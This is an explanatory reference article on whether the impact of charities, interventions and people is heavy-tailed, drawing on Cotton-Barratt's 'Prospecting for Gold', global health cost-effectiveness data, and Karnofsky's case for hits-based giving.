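# Heavy-tailed impact and hits-based giving in effective altruism and AI safety

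## What does it mean to say that impact is heavy-tailed?

Effective altruism is a social movement whose members look for the ways to do the most good through donations, careers or volunteer work. The philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill (2016), who helped found it, date its community to 2009. Many effective altruists think that impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common enough for a few cases to make up much of the total. On this view, a small share of projects, grants and people accounts for most of what all of them achieve together.

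Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016), of Oxford University, set out this claim and some of its practical consequences in *Prospecting for Gold*, a talk at that year's EAGx conference in Oxford. Gold in the talk stands for whatever the listener values, such as happier and better educated people, less suffering, or a better chance that humanity one day reaches the stars. Cotton-Barratt used a simple stand-in because complicated values can be distracting, and the methods for finding valuable things are much the same whatever the things are.

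Cotton-Barratt thinks that opportunities to do good are distributed more like gold than like sunlight. Most places have almost no gold and a few have a thick seam, so a miner's success depends mostly on where they dig. Sunlight also varies from place to place, but the amount of solar electricity generated depends more on the number of panels than on their exact location.

His human example is Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet virologist born in Ukraine. In 1958 Zhdanov, then a deputy minister of health, urged the World Health Assembly to eradicate smallpox within ten years, when nobody had yet eradicated any disease. According to the Future of Life Institute, which gave him a posthumous award in 2020, he also persuaded the Soviet Union to donate 25 million doses of vaccine to start the work. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and UNICEF estimates that its eradication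 has saved close to 200 million lives. Cotton-Barratt credits Zhdanov with probably tens of millions of those lives, while *Viktor Zdanov*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits him with 15 million. Any such estimate depends on a guess about how long it would have taken for somebody else to make the proposal. Even 15 million is far more than almost anyone saves, though a single case cannot show how much of the total impact such people account for.

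Cotton-Barratt has broader grounds for thinking that impact is heavy-tailed. Incomes around the world are heavy-tailed, as are many other quantities that arise in complex systems with many interacting parts. He also compares direct famine relief with research on how to feed vast numbers of people if agriculture collapses, and finds the research much more effective. This comparison covers only two options, and it won't persuade anyone who doubts his finding that there is a heavy tail. His only figures on the impact of good works come from the DCP2 estimates for health interventions in poor countries.

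If impact is distributed like gold, small samples are misleading. Measuring five random people gives a decent idea of average height, but searching five random places gives a bad idea of how much gold the world has. Probably none of the five has any, and the estimate is far too low. If one of them sits on a seam, the estimate is far too high. Cotton-Barratt concludes that trying a lot of things and seeing what works best is not a good enough method, because nobody can try enough of them or measure the results well enough. Most of what altruists are after is also harder to recognise than gold that has been dug up.

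### Heavy-tailed, lognormal, power law

Statisticians have no single definition of a heavy tail. Max Daniel lists eight definitions in *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'* and notes that they do not cover the same distributions. Some require infinite variance. A common, looser definition requires only that the tail thin out more slowly than an exponential curve, in which each step of a given length removes the same fraction of the remaining cases. Daniel thinks the looser definition is safe for most purposes in effective altruism, and it has the advantage of including the lognormal.

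A quantity follows a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. The quantity is always positive, and most of its values are small while a few are much larger. Its spread depends on one number, σ, the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. If σ is 1, a value one standard deviation above the median on the log scale is about 2.7 times the median, and a value two standard deviations above is about 7.4 times the median.

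In a power law, the probability density at size x is proportional to x^(−α), usually only above some minimum size. Above that minimum, each doubling of size cuts the number of cases at least that large by the same factor. In a lognormal, that factor grows as size increases, so a power-law tail is eventually heavier. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the populations of American towns as an example. The average in the 2000 census was 8,226, and New York had about a thousand times as many people, whereas nobody is even three times as tall as the average man.

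Graphs of these distributions can be confusing because there are two kinds. Jeff Kaufman's *Two Distribution Graphs* (2016) describes a conference talk that put a bell curve next to a power law to show that finding the best option gains much more under the power law. The bell curve was a histogram, in which a tall bar means a common result, but the power law was a row of cases from worst to best, in which a tall bar means a good result. As a result, the arrow meant to lead from a random plan to the best plan led to the most ordinary plan on the bell curve. Kaufman still agreed with the speaker's conclusion. Cotton-Barratt shows both kinds of graph, and in his second kind the area under the line is the total amount of gold.

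### Why multiplication stretches the tail

Cotton-Barratt treats the value of a piece of work as roughly the product of three factors: how much good there is to do in the area, how effective the intervention is compared with others there, and how good the team is compared with others that might carry it out. A great team working on something unimportant achieves little, and so does a mediocre team with an excellent plan.

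Suppose that each of the three factors can be either 1 or 10, which makes eight equally likely combinations. If value were the sum of the factors, the eight results would range from 3 to 30, and the best would account for 23% of the total. Since value is the product of the same factors, the results range from 1 to 1,000, and the best accounts for 75%.

When many independent factors are multiplied, the logarithm of the product is the sum of the factors' logarithms. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms, none of them dominant, approximately follows a bell curve, so the product itself is approximately lognormal. The variances of the logarithms also add, so three independent factors whose logarithms each have a standard deviation (σ) of 1 give a product with a σ of √3, or about 1.73.

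If the separate factors are already lognormal, their product is exactly lognormal, even with only three of them. Each of Cotton-Barratt's three factors is also plausibly itself a product of other factors. He splits the first, the area, into scale, tractability and uncrowdedness (roughly, how big the problem is, how easy it is to make progress on, and how few people work on it), and multiplies these too. A team's output is presumably also roughly a product of skill, drive and time, since a gifted researcher with no time produces nothing.

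Independence is the weaker assumption. If good teams seek out good areas, the factors reinforce one another and the product varies more than the formula predicts; if good areas become crowded, it varies less. Daniel also reports a more basic objection from a 2014 paper by the philosopher Aidan Lyon, who argues that the central limit theorem does not explain why bell curves are so common in nature. The same criticism applies to the lognormal. Lyon would instead appeal to maximum entropy, the principle of choosing the distribution that assumes least beyond the known facts. If we know only the mean and variance of a quantity's logarithm, that distribution is again the lognormal. The multiplicative argument is therefore a good reason to expect a long tail, but a weaker reason to expect a particular shape.

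The traditional way to test whether data follow a power law is to plot the frequencies on logarithmic axes and look for the straight line that a power law produces. But a lognormal can look nearly straight too. When Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, all three looked roughly straight in the tail. In the stricter test they proposed, a researcher fits a power law to the data, generates many artificial data sets from the fitted law, and counts how often the artificial sets stray further from their own best fit than the real data do from theirs. The researcher rejects the power law if this happens in a tenth of cases or fewer, and otherwise compares its likelihood with that of rival distributions.

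They applied this to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws, from the sizes of wars to the sales of bestselling books. Seven failed the first test. The other 17 were consistent with a power law, but only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, was truly convincing. They could rule out a lognormal in only one case. For cities, wars, book sales, scientific citations and several others, both distributions remained plausible, and Clauset and colleagues doubted that any test could separate them without an extremely large data set. With 100 observations or fewer, their method could not reject a power law for data they had generated from a different distribution, so a list of a hundred evaluated charities would probably be too small to rule one out either.

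### A worked example

For a lognormal, the share of the total that belongs to the top fraction p of cases is

Φ(σ − z),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve (the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point) and z is the point with a proportion p above it. The formula is less mysterious than it looks. Counting cases by their size, instead of one by one, moves the bell curve of logarithms σ standard deviations to the right. The top fraction starts z standard deviations above the centre of the old curve, hence z − σ above the centre of the new one, and the part of the new curve beyond that point is Φ(σ − z).

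With σ = 1.75, close to the value for the three equal factors above, the mean is e^(σ²/2), or about 4.6, times the median. The top 20% (z = 0.84) account for Φ(0.91), or about 82%, of the total. The top 1% (z = 2.33) account for Φ(−0.58), or about 28%, and the bottom half for 4%. The table compares this distribution with a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and with the "80–20" power law that Kaufman used (α of about 2.16 in the notation above).

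| | Bell curve | Lognormal, σ = 1.75 | 80–20 power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 20% | 23% | 82% | 80% |
| Share of the top 1% | 1.3% | 28% | 53% |
| Share of the top 0.1% | 0.13% | 9% | 38% |
| 90th percentile, as a multiple of the mean | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The lognormal and the power law give nearly the same figure for the top fifth but differ by a factor of four for the top thousandth. Clauset and colleagues warn that two curves that are indistinguishable over the range of the data may give enormously different estimates for rare, huge events beyond it. A funder therefore can't tell from an "80–20 rule" how much they would gain by holding out for the very best project.

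The term "heavy-tailed" is even less specific, so it is more useful to ask how large σ is. A lognormal with a σ of 0.1 is heavy-tailed by the looser definition, but its top fifth holds 23% of the total, the same as for the bell curve. A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, pointed out that when people call something heavy-tailed, they usually mean that much of the total is in the top 1% or 0.1%, but many distributions that meet the mathematical definition are far less concentrated.

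The example also supports the warning about five samples. With σ = 1.75, 81% of cases lie below the mean, so the chance that all five draws do is 0.81 to the fifth power, or about 35%. About 95% of five-draw samples contain nothing from the top 1%. In the rest, a single top-1% case is enough to raise the sample average to at least two and a half times the true mean. For the bell curve, an average of five draws is typically within 4 or 5% of the true mean. The lognormal requires about 10,000 draws for the same precision, and no foundation will run 10,000 comparable projects to estimate their average value.

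### When the 90th percentile is bad news

Cotton-Barratt argues that when impact is heavy-tailed, learning that a project is only at the 90th percentile may lower one's opinion of it. Before learning anything about the project, one should allow for the possibility that it is among the very best, and most of the value is in the 99th percentile. He adds that this is true for "a fairly extreme distribution". The talk gives no figure for how extreme, and the calculation that follows is this reference's own.

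If we know nothing about a project, its expected value is the mean of the distribution, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Learning that the project is at the 90th percentile lowers our estimate of its value only if the 90th percentile is below the mean. In a lognormal distribution, the 90th percentile is e^(1.28σ) times the median and the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, so the mean is higher only if σ²/2 exceeds 1.28σ, or σ exceeds about 2.56. At that point, the mean is about 27 times the median and the top tenth of projects holds 90% of the total value. If σ is 1.75, the 90th percentile is twice the mean, so learning that a project is at the 90th percentile should double our estimate.

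So the remark holds only if the spread is wider than in the worked example, and slightly wider than the remark's own premise implies. The top 1% of a lognormal holds more than half of the total once σ passes 2.33, but between 2.33 and 2.56 the 90th percentile is still mildly good news. Under the 80–20 power law, the 90th percentile is almost exactly at the point where good news turns to bad.

A weaker version of the claim holds even when the spread is moderate. At σ = 1.75, a project at the 99th percentile is about six times as good as one at the 90th. Someone who has found a project at the 90th percentile therefore has reason to keep looking, if they can do so without spending much time or money and can recognise a better project when they find it. The second condition is harder to meet.

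### How far the tail extends

Near the end of the talk, Cotton-Barratt said how sure he was of each of his claims. He considered it pretty robust that opportunities start out with a heavy-tailed distribution, since the pattern appears in so many fields and there is theory to explain it. He said that how far out the tail goes is an open empirical question. He was also unsure which factor varies most. Interventions within global health seemed to him to differ by three or four orders of magnitude, and areas perhaps by more, but he had no real view on teams.

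His main reservation is that differences in impact may shrink as people act on the claim. In ordinary markets, people abandon trades that lose money and copy the ones that make others rich. As the lucrative trades become crowded, their returns fall and the spread of profits narrows. Similarly, if altruists are good at finding the best opportunities and consistently take them, the best of what remains may not be much better than the rest.

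The mechanism depends on uncrowdedness, or how little work an area already receives. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, the value of a little extra work in an area is the value of solving one more percent of the problem, times the percentage of the problem that one percent more work would solve, divided by the amount of work already going on. If two areas are equally tractable and receive the same effort, but one has ten times as much at stake, an extra hour there does ten times as much good. Once that area has attracted ten times the effort of the other, an extra hour does equal good in either, even though its problem is still ten times as big. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of mass vaccination, which he understood had probably been the best thing to fund in global health some 15 to 20 years earlier. The Gates Foundation then paid for a lot of it, and the best remaining option did less good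 per dollar.

It is hard to say how far this has gone. Markets correct themselves because traders notice when they are losing money, but a charity can do very little good for years without anybody noticing. Cotton-Barratt did not think the market in good works was properly efficient, did not know how efficient it was, and hoped that a growing movement would make the distribution less heavy-tailed. If it does, the record of past projects will show a heavier tail than the opportunities open to donors today, because some past successes, such as eradicating smallpox, cannot be repeated.

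## How much do interventions and people differ, and can it be known in advance?

The figures that effective altruists cite most often come from health care in poor countries. The second edition of the World Bank's *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2, 2006) estimates what health interventions achieve for their cost. *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord 2013) compares 108 of them. Benefits are measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which add the years a person loses by dying early to the years they live with a disability, weighted by its severity. Someone who is deaf for ten years, at a weight of 0.333, and then dies five years early loses 10 × 0.333 + 5 = 8.33 DALYs.

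The estimates ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. The best intervention was therefore about 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst and 60 times as cost-effective as the median, though later accounts often give these ratios as 10,000 and 50. If a donor funded all 108 interventions equally, the top 20% would produce 80% of the benefit. Even among interventions for HIV/AIDS, educating high-risk groups averted 1,400 times as many DALYs per dollar as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, an AIDS-related illness.

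Ord accepted that the true values might vary less than the estimates. He pointed out that even if the best interventions were ten times worse than estimated and the worst were ten times better, the best would still be 150 times as good as the worst. But the worst intervention is a poor baseline, because the ratio grows without limit as its value approaches zero. A donor who picked at random could expect the mean, which is 23 DALYs per $1,000 in DCP2, so the best intervention is about 13 times as good as a random pick.

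### Data from other fields

80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do good. In its *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?*, Benjamin Todd (2023) gathered all the comparable data he could find. The table shows his main data sets. DCP3 is the third edition of the World Bank report, WHO-CHOICE is a World Health Organization project, and NICE is the body that assesses treatments for the British health service. NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are close enough to averted DALYs for this purpose.

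| Data set | Unit | Median | Mean | Mean of top 2.5% | Top 2.5% ÷ median | Top 2.5% ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCP2, health in poor countries | DALYs averted per $1,000 | 5 | 23 | 250 | 52 | 11 |
| DCP3, health in poor countries | DALYs averted per $1,000 | 4 | 17 | 170 | 38 | 10 |
| WHO-CHOICE, average costs | DALYs averted per 1,000 international dollars | 12 | 29 | 310 | 25 | 10 |
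| WHO-CHOICE, incremental costs | DALYs averted per 1,000 international dollars | 7 | 41 | 670 | 93 | 16 |
| NICE, British public health | QALYs per £1,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 120 | 15 |
| US social programmes, beneficial ones only | Benefit ÷ cost | 5 | 22 | 360 | 68 | 16 |
| Education in poorer countries | Adjusted school years per $100 | 0.64 | 7.1 | 140 | 220 | 20 |
| Climate policies | Tonnes of CO₂ avoided per $1,000 | 10 | 23 | 180 | 18 | 8 |

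Across these sets, the top 2.5% of interventions are roughly 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as the median and 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean. If a donor funded every intervention equally, the top 2.5% would produce between 20% and 50% of the total benefit. The figures for the top 2.5% are unreliable for small data sets, because they rest on very few interventions. The education set has 41 interventions and the climate set about 20, so a single estimate determines the top 2.5% figure in each.

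The lognormal distribution from the worked example above, with a σ of 1.75, fits the DCP2 estimates fairly well. Both have a mean 4.6 times the median, and the lognormal puts 82% of the total in the top fifth of interventions. But it overstates the share from the best 2.5%, which is 42% of the total in the lognormal and a little over a quarter in the DCP2 estimates.

The pattern is weaker in some fields. Among school interventions collected by Britain's Education Endowment Foundation, the mean is barely above the median, and the top 2.5% are only 2.2 times as good as the mean. Todd suggests that this is partly because most of the figures average many studies, which removes noise. If so, some of the spread in the other data sets is noise. Among American criminal justice programmes, the top 2.5% return 19.8 times their cost, compared with a mean of 6.8 times.

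Effect sizes in AidGrade, a database of development programmes, roughly follow a bell curve rather than the usual long-tailed distribution. But effect sizes don't measure what a programme costs or how much its outcome matters, so curing a fifth of patients of the common cold would score the same as curing a fifth of them of cancer. Todd expects a long tail to appear once both factors are included. This is plausible because dividing by cost widened the spread in the data sets he checked, but nobody has shown it for AidGrade.

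About 70 of the roughly 370 American social programmes (19%) left people worse off. Their mean benefit–cost ratio was −8, and the worst 2.5% averaged −140. The mean for the whole collection was still positive.

### Judging before and measuring after

All these figures are ex post, meaning they were measured after the results were known. A donor has to choose ex ante, before the results are known. Todd illustrates the difference with a lottery in which 1,000 people buy tickets and one wins. The payoffs are very unequal ex post, even though every ticket was worth the same ex ante. If many interventions looked equally promising and a few happened to succeed, the measured spread is weak evidence of how much a donor could have gained by choosing carefully.

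Measurement error has a similar effect. An intervention usually tops a list partly because it is very good and partly because the errors in its estimate happened to be favourable. A second measurement is unlikely to be as lucky, so the estimate tends to fall, which is known as regression to the mean. The errors are often large. The economist Eva Vivalt found that a typical study's result differs by almost 100% from the average effect in earlier studies of the same kind of programme.

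The size of the correction depends on how closely measured values match true ones. Suppose that measured cost-effectiveness is lognormal with a σ of 1.75, and that errors are independent of the true values and as likely to multiply them by a given factor as to divide them by it. An intervention measured two standard deviations above the median on the log scale is 2 × 1.75 = 3.5 above it, so it looks e^3.5, or about 33, times as good. If r is the correlation between the measured and true logarithms, our best guess is that the intervention's true logarithm is r² × 3.5 above the median. The true logarithm varies around that guess with a variance of r²(1 − r²) × 1.75². To get the expected value, we add half of that variance to the guess before converting back from logarithms, because the mean of a lognormal is higher than its median.

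With a correlation of 0.9, the sum is 2.84 + 0.24 = 3.07, so the intervention is about 22 times as good as the median, and the donor should divide the measured value by about 1.5. With a correlation of 0.5, the sum is 0.88 + 0.29 = 1.16, so the intervention is only 3.2 times as good as the median, and the donor should divide by about ten.

The advantage over a random pick shrinks less than this, because noise inflates the measured mean as well. The intervention's measured value is 7.2 times the measured mean, while its expected true value is 6.2 times the true mean if the correlation is 0.9 and 2.2 times if it is 0.5. Careful selection from poor data still helps, but a donor who expected a sevenfold gain would get about a twofold one.

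Todd reports a much larger correction, a 50-fold reduction at a correlation of 0.5, but it comes from a flaw in the method he borrowed. Lewis (2014), in *Expected value estimates you can take (somewhat) literally*, started from an estimate that malaria nets avert a DALY for $45, or 2,222 DALYs per $100,000. He took the logarithm, multiplied it by 0.9 and converted back, which raised the cost to $97 per DALY. But shrinking the logarithm towards zero shrinks the estimate towards one DALY per $100,000, a value that depends only on the choice of units. A commenter on Lewis's post showed that counting DALYs per $10,000 would have given $77. At a correlation of 0.5, the rule takes the square root of 2,222, which divides the estimate by 47, close to Todd's figure. If the rule shrank the estimate towards the DCP2 median instead, the reduction would be about twofold.

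Error also distorts the apparent shape of the tail. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* reports that a power law fits the cost-effectiveness of 93 interventions from DCP3 well, with an α of about 2.11 in the notation used above, close to the 80–20 law. But a lognormal fitted at least as well. In simulations with large errors (a σ of 1), data with a true α of 2.8 produced an average estimate of 2.11. In a pure power law, the top 1% holds 63% of the total if α is 2.11 and 13% if it is 2.8.

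### Deworming and bednets

DCP2 put the cost of treating intestinal worms at $3.41 per DALY, making it the second-best intervention in the report. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, spent months obtaining the spreadsheet behind that number. Its *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011) identifies five errors in the spreadsheet. Nearly all the estimated benefit came from preventing one symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. The spreadsheet counted every child at risk of the symptom as having it, which overstated the number of cases 20-fold. It also applied a figure for a million children to a group of about 209,000, and used a disability weight of 0.463 instead of the correct 0.024.

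Correcting the errors raised the cost to $326.43 per DALY, or about 3 DALYs per $1,000, which moved the intervention from near the top of the list to below the median. GiveWell thought the corrected figure was too pessimistic and put its own best estimate at $30 to $80 per DALY. The chapter had 18 authors, including many of the leading experts on these worms, but GiveWell inferred from the errors that no independent expert had checked the calculation. Such mistakes can be far larger than the well-behaved noise in the worked example, and they are most likely to go unnoticed when they make an intervention look good enough to recommend.

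By 2022 GiveWell had come to think that deworming probably does little but has a small chance of greatly raising children's incomes in later life. Because the pills are so cheap, that chance was enough to make deworming's expected value similar to that of malaria nets. The estimate remains sensitive to assumptions about those incomes. Cohen's *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay* describes an adjustment GiveWell made after the Happier Lives Institute, another research group, criticised how it accounted for the benefits fading. *Economic losers*, by Lewit-Mendes, Joshi and colleagues, puts deworming at 6 to 10 times the cost-effectiveness of giving people cash, while GiveWell puts it at 12 to 19 times.

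Insecticide-treated bednets are still recommended, but their estimated cost-effectiveness has fallen sharply. DCP2 estimated that they avert 90 DALYs per $1,000. In 2022 GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes them, could save a life for just under $5,000 in some countries. At 30 DALYs per life, that is about 6 DALYs per $1,000, or one-fifteenth of the DCP2 estimate. Todd attributes some of the fall to donors having already funded the best opportunities, and most of it to regression to the mean from inaccurate estimates. The newer figure is barely above the old DCP2 median of 5, but this comparison is unfair to bednets because nobody has scrutinized the median intervention as closely.

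### What a donor can expect to gain

After allowing for these problems, Todd guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable interventions in a field are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, with the lower end more likely. He thinks including interventions that nobody can measure in advance might widen the gap by a further factor of 2 to 10. He says he has no data for this second guess, which he bases on his impression of other people's cost-effectiveness estimates.

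He also gives reasons to think the data understate the spread. Researchers tend to run trials of interventions that already look promising, so the data leave out the hopeless ones. Charities may also carry out the same intervention with different skill, which he thinks makes about a twofold difference between plausibly good organisations. Location can matter more, because a bed net prevents more deaths where the malaria death rate is higher. The rate in Burkina Faso is about five times that in Kenya and 50 times that in India.

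The most important omission is work that is hard to test in trials, such as research and lobbying, which includes many of philanthropy's greatest successes. Smallpox eradication cost perhaps $25 per life saved, or more than 1,000 DALYs averted per $1,000, several times the best figure in DCP2. But that figure reflects the campaign's success. The campaign could have failed, so its expected value beforehand was lower.

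### The "1000x" claim

Some effective altruists say that the best charities do 1,000 times as much good as the average one, and others dispute this. *Distribution of cost-effectiveness*, an EA Forum reference page, similarly claims that some causes are thousands of times more cost-effective than others. In its example, which Ord also uses, training a guide dog for a blind American costs about $40,000, while surgery to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye infection, costs less than $20 per person cured, so the same money could cure more than 2,000 people.

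People who make the claim often cite DCP2, but it cannot support the claim. The best intervention in DCP2 is 60 times as good as the median, and the estimates cover health interventions in poor countries, not charities in general. Many charities campaign for political change or try to change attitudes, and a low or missing measurement of their impact does not show that they achieve little.

However, donors can choose between fields as well as within them. Even the top 2.5% of NICE's British interventions do less per pound than the average DCP2 intervention does per dollar. Todd's ratios are also capped, because the average of the top 2.5% can't exceed 40 times the overall mean. A charity that passed a much stricter selection could be further ahead. In a 2020 survey by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, the median expert in global health thought the best charity in the field was about 100 times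 as cost-effective as the average. Todd thinks problem areas often differ by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

A ratio of 1,000 is credible for some pairs of options in different fields, and Ord's comparison is a real example. But none of Todd's data sets contains anything like a representative sample of charities, so "1,000 times the average charity" is not based on a measured average. Within a single field, the data are evidence against a ratio that large.

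Brian Tomasik, in *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness* (2014), doubts that the ratios are so large, even between fields. He thinks many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times, and those in the same field by less than about five times. These estimates exclude the worst half of registered charities and compare expected value, as someone would judge it in advance after years of study.

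His main argument is that every charity has side effects, such as training staff, spreading ideas and drawing donors towards or away from other causes. A charity that is outstanding at its main task is unlikely to be equally outstanding at all of these. In his example, charity A scores 1,000 on its main task and charity B scores 1. On three side effects, A scores 10, 40 and −20, and B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so the ratio between the charities falls from 1,000 to 147.

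The example depends on adding the effects together. *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014), a reply to Tomasik, proposes multiplying them instead. If total impact is the direct effect D times a factor F for its later consequences, the expected impact is E[D] × E[F], and a 1,000-fold difference in E[D] carries through to the total. This works only if D and F are uncorrelated and F has the same average for both charities. Multiplying seems reasonable for consequences that grow with the direct effect, such as the later work of people whose lives a charity saved. The effects of staff training and publicity depend more on how much a charity spends than on how well its programme works, so Tomasik's additive model suits them better.

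Tomasik also argues, like Cotton-Barratt, that outstanding opportunities attract other donors, so a further gift changes less than a charity's record suggests. His example was research on controlling advanced AI, which he guessed received about $1 million a year in 2014. Returns looked immense because so few people worked on it, but he expected the field to become mainstream, and by 2017 he thought this had largely happened. He conceded that early money might be valuable because it helps a field become mainstream. His argument is about additional donations, and he accepts that people can differ much more than donations do.

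### People

Max Daniel and Todd reviewed the evidence on people in 2021 in *How much does performance differ between people*. The table gives some of their figures for the top performers' share of the total. Several come from curves that researchers fitted to the data.

| Group and measure | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator start-ups, founders' equity | – | over 80% | – |
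| Bestselling novelists, weeks on the *New York Times* list | 68% | 46% | 32% |
| Scientists with long careers, citations | 34% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Scientists with long careers, papers | 24% | 4.0% | 0.59% |
| Medium-complexity jobs such as cook, output | 31% | 3.7% | 0.41% |
| Low-complexity jobs such as mail carrier, output | 27% | 3.0% | 0.33% |

Outcomes vary far more among start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator than in any other group here. About three quarters of start-up founders end up with nothing. The figures for scientists are much closer to those for cooks. The comparison is rough because the tail usually looks heavier within a more select group, and these groups were selected in different ways. The novelists had all spent at least six weeks on the list, and the scientists had all published for decades.

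80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?*, Todd's summary of the review, warns that even a good predictor of output may not help predict the most extreme results. If output is the sum of intelligence and luck, and only luck is heavy-tailed, then intelligence predicts output, but the extreme results are still mostly due to luck.

The best evidence comes from scientists' careers. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016) modelled a paper's citations as the product of an ability factor that stays constant over a scientist's career and luck that varies from paper to paper. They fitted the model to 2,887 physicists with long careers. Luck mattered most for any single paper, but it largely averaged out over a career, so differences in total citations came mainly from ability. They could estimate a scientist's ability factor from the first 20 to 50 papers and predict later citation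 scores reasonably well.

Daniel and Todd conclude that performance in science is heavy-tailed ex ante. This is true in the mathematical sense, but the predictable part is not very concentrated. The top 1% of scientists hold 3.1% of the ability factor's total, a smaller share than the top 1% of cooks have of cooking. Someone who knew every scientist's ability and how many papers each would write could expect the top 1% to receive roughly 6% of citations. The evidence from mathematics is similar. Each additional point at the International Mathematical Olympiad is associated with 4.5% more citations later, so the full range of 0 to 42 points corresponds to a sixfold difference.

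The same objection applies to the argument that performance must be heavy-tailed because it is a product of several abilities. If performance is the product of two independent abilities, each normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, like IQ scores, the top 1% of people produce about 1.6% of the total. After the review, Daniel and Todd were a little less confident that extremely heavy tails are common ex ante, but their best guess is still that tails are at least moderately heavy in complex work whose results can spread widely.

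Readers of *How much does performance differ between people* also argued that its measures can overstate differences in talent. The top 1% of bestselling authors stay on the bestseller list more than 25 times as long as the median one, but they need not be 25 times as talented. When most buyers choose the same few books, a small advantage can bring a huge reward. Citations may work the same way. If the second-best scientist would have made much the same discovery, funding the best one gains far less than you would expect from their citation counts.

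Another reader pointed to a Canadian programme that rates inventions for a small fee. Many inventors go ahead despite a bad rating, which makes it possible to check the forecasts. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest. The raters could evidently tell promising ideas from bad ones, but a yes-or-no measure of success cannot show whether they could have picked out the few that made the most money.

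## What is hits-based giving, and when does the argument for it hold?

A funder who cannot predict which few projects will do most of the good can still back many and rely on the rare successes to make up for the failures. Holden Karnofsky defended this strategy in *Hits-based giving* (2016) on behalf of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he then led. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

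Karnofsky compares two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, so it would prevent 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths in expectation. He considers the two equally promising. Someone investing their own savings would normally prefer the safe option, because a second million is worth less to them than the first. But saving the five-thousandth life matters as much as saving the first, so a donor choosing between grants has less reason to prefer the safe one.

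The example gives no reason to prefer risky grants, and Karnofsky said he had no basic preference between risky and safe ones. His case for seeking hits depends on the further claim that the options with the highest expected value will often be risky.

According to the essay, Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. People often misremember this as a prediction that 90% of grants will fail. Karnofsky did expect many failures for each success, but he gave no figure and did not specify how many grants would be that risky. In *Hits-Based Giving*, an updated version of the essay, Coefficient Giving expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to produce a disproportionate share of the good.

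### Three reasons to expect hits

Karnofsky's first reason for favoring hits-based giving is the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on crop yields in poor countries that helped start the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States spent heavily on long-term legal projects whose success nobody could predict, and according to the political scientist Steve Teles, these donors changed how the legal profession works. Karnofsky thinks that a portfolio with one such success and many similar projects that failed would probably still have done very well.

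He picked these cases because they succeeded, so they don't show whether donors made 50 comparable gambles for each success or 50,000. If a hit does 1,000 times as much good as a safe grant of the same size, the gambles do more good than safe grants only if more than one in 1,000 succeeds. The three stories do show that a donor can sometimes achieve something enormous without strong evidence beforehand, which is enough to refute a rule against ever trying. Coefficient Giving's current list replaces the legal movement with the March of Dimes, the charity that funded Jonas Salk's polio vaccine despite scientists' doubts, but its cases were also picked because they succeeded.

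His second reason is comparative advantage. Governments have to justify their spending to voters, and companies have to make a profit. A foundation can wait decades for results and support ideas that few people understand. This is a good reason to think that foundations should take most of the long shots worth taking, but it doesn't help much in deciding how many are worth taking.

The third reason is an analogy with venture capital, where a few investments produce most of the profit. Karnofsky cites *Black Swan Farming*, a 2012 essay by Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator. But concentrated returns need not be high on average. A lottery pays nearly all its prize money to a few people, and the average ticket loses money. Da Rin, Hellmann and Puri reviewed the research on venture capital in 2011 and found that average returns were roughly equal to the stock market's, though they varied widely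 between firms.

Philanthropists might do better than that because they have fewer rivals for the best opportunities, or worse because their failures are harder to notice. Either way, the strategy requires some skill at picking long shots. A funder without it would get the average result of the available projects, which could easily be lower than the value of a proven health charity.

### What Karnofsky drops and what he keeps

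Karnofsky rejects any principle that would systematically rule out the biggest hits, even if that principle is sensible elsewhere. He does not require strong evidence, because gathering it takes sustained effort and money, and an idea that has already received both has probably attracted other funders. He also does not defer to experts, since early work that changes expert opinion could itself be a hit, but he would think it a bad sign if no expert agreed with him.

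Karnofsky also did not try to justify each grant fully in writing. Staff who expect to defend a decision in public may avoid grants whose merits are hard to explain, so he wanted other staff to write the public account after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea. He also gave less weight than usual to avoiding conflicts of interest. He lived with other people interested in effective altruism, and a rule excluding friends would have deprived him of some of the advisers he valued most. Instead, he proposed to disclose such ties to decision-makers, look for the best opposing arguments, and consult staff who had no ties to the applicant.

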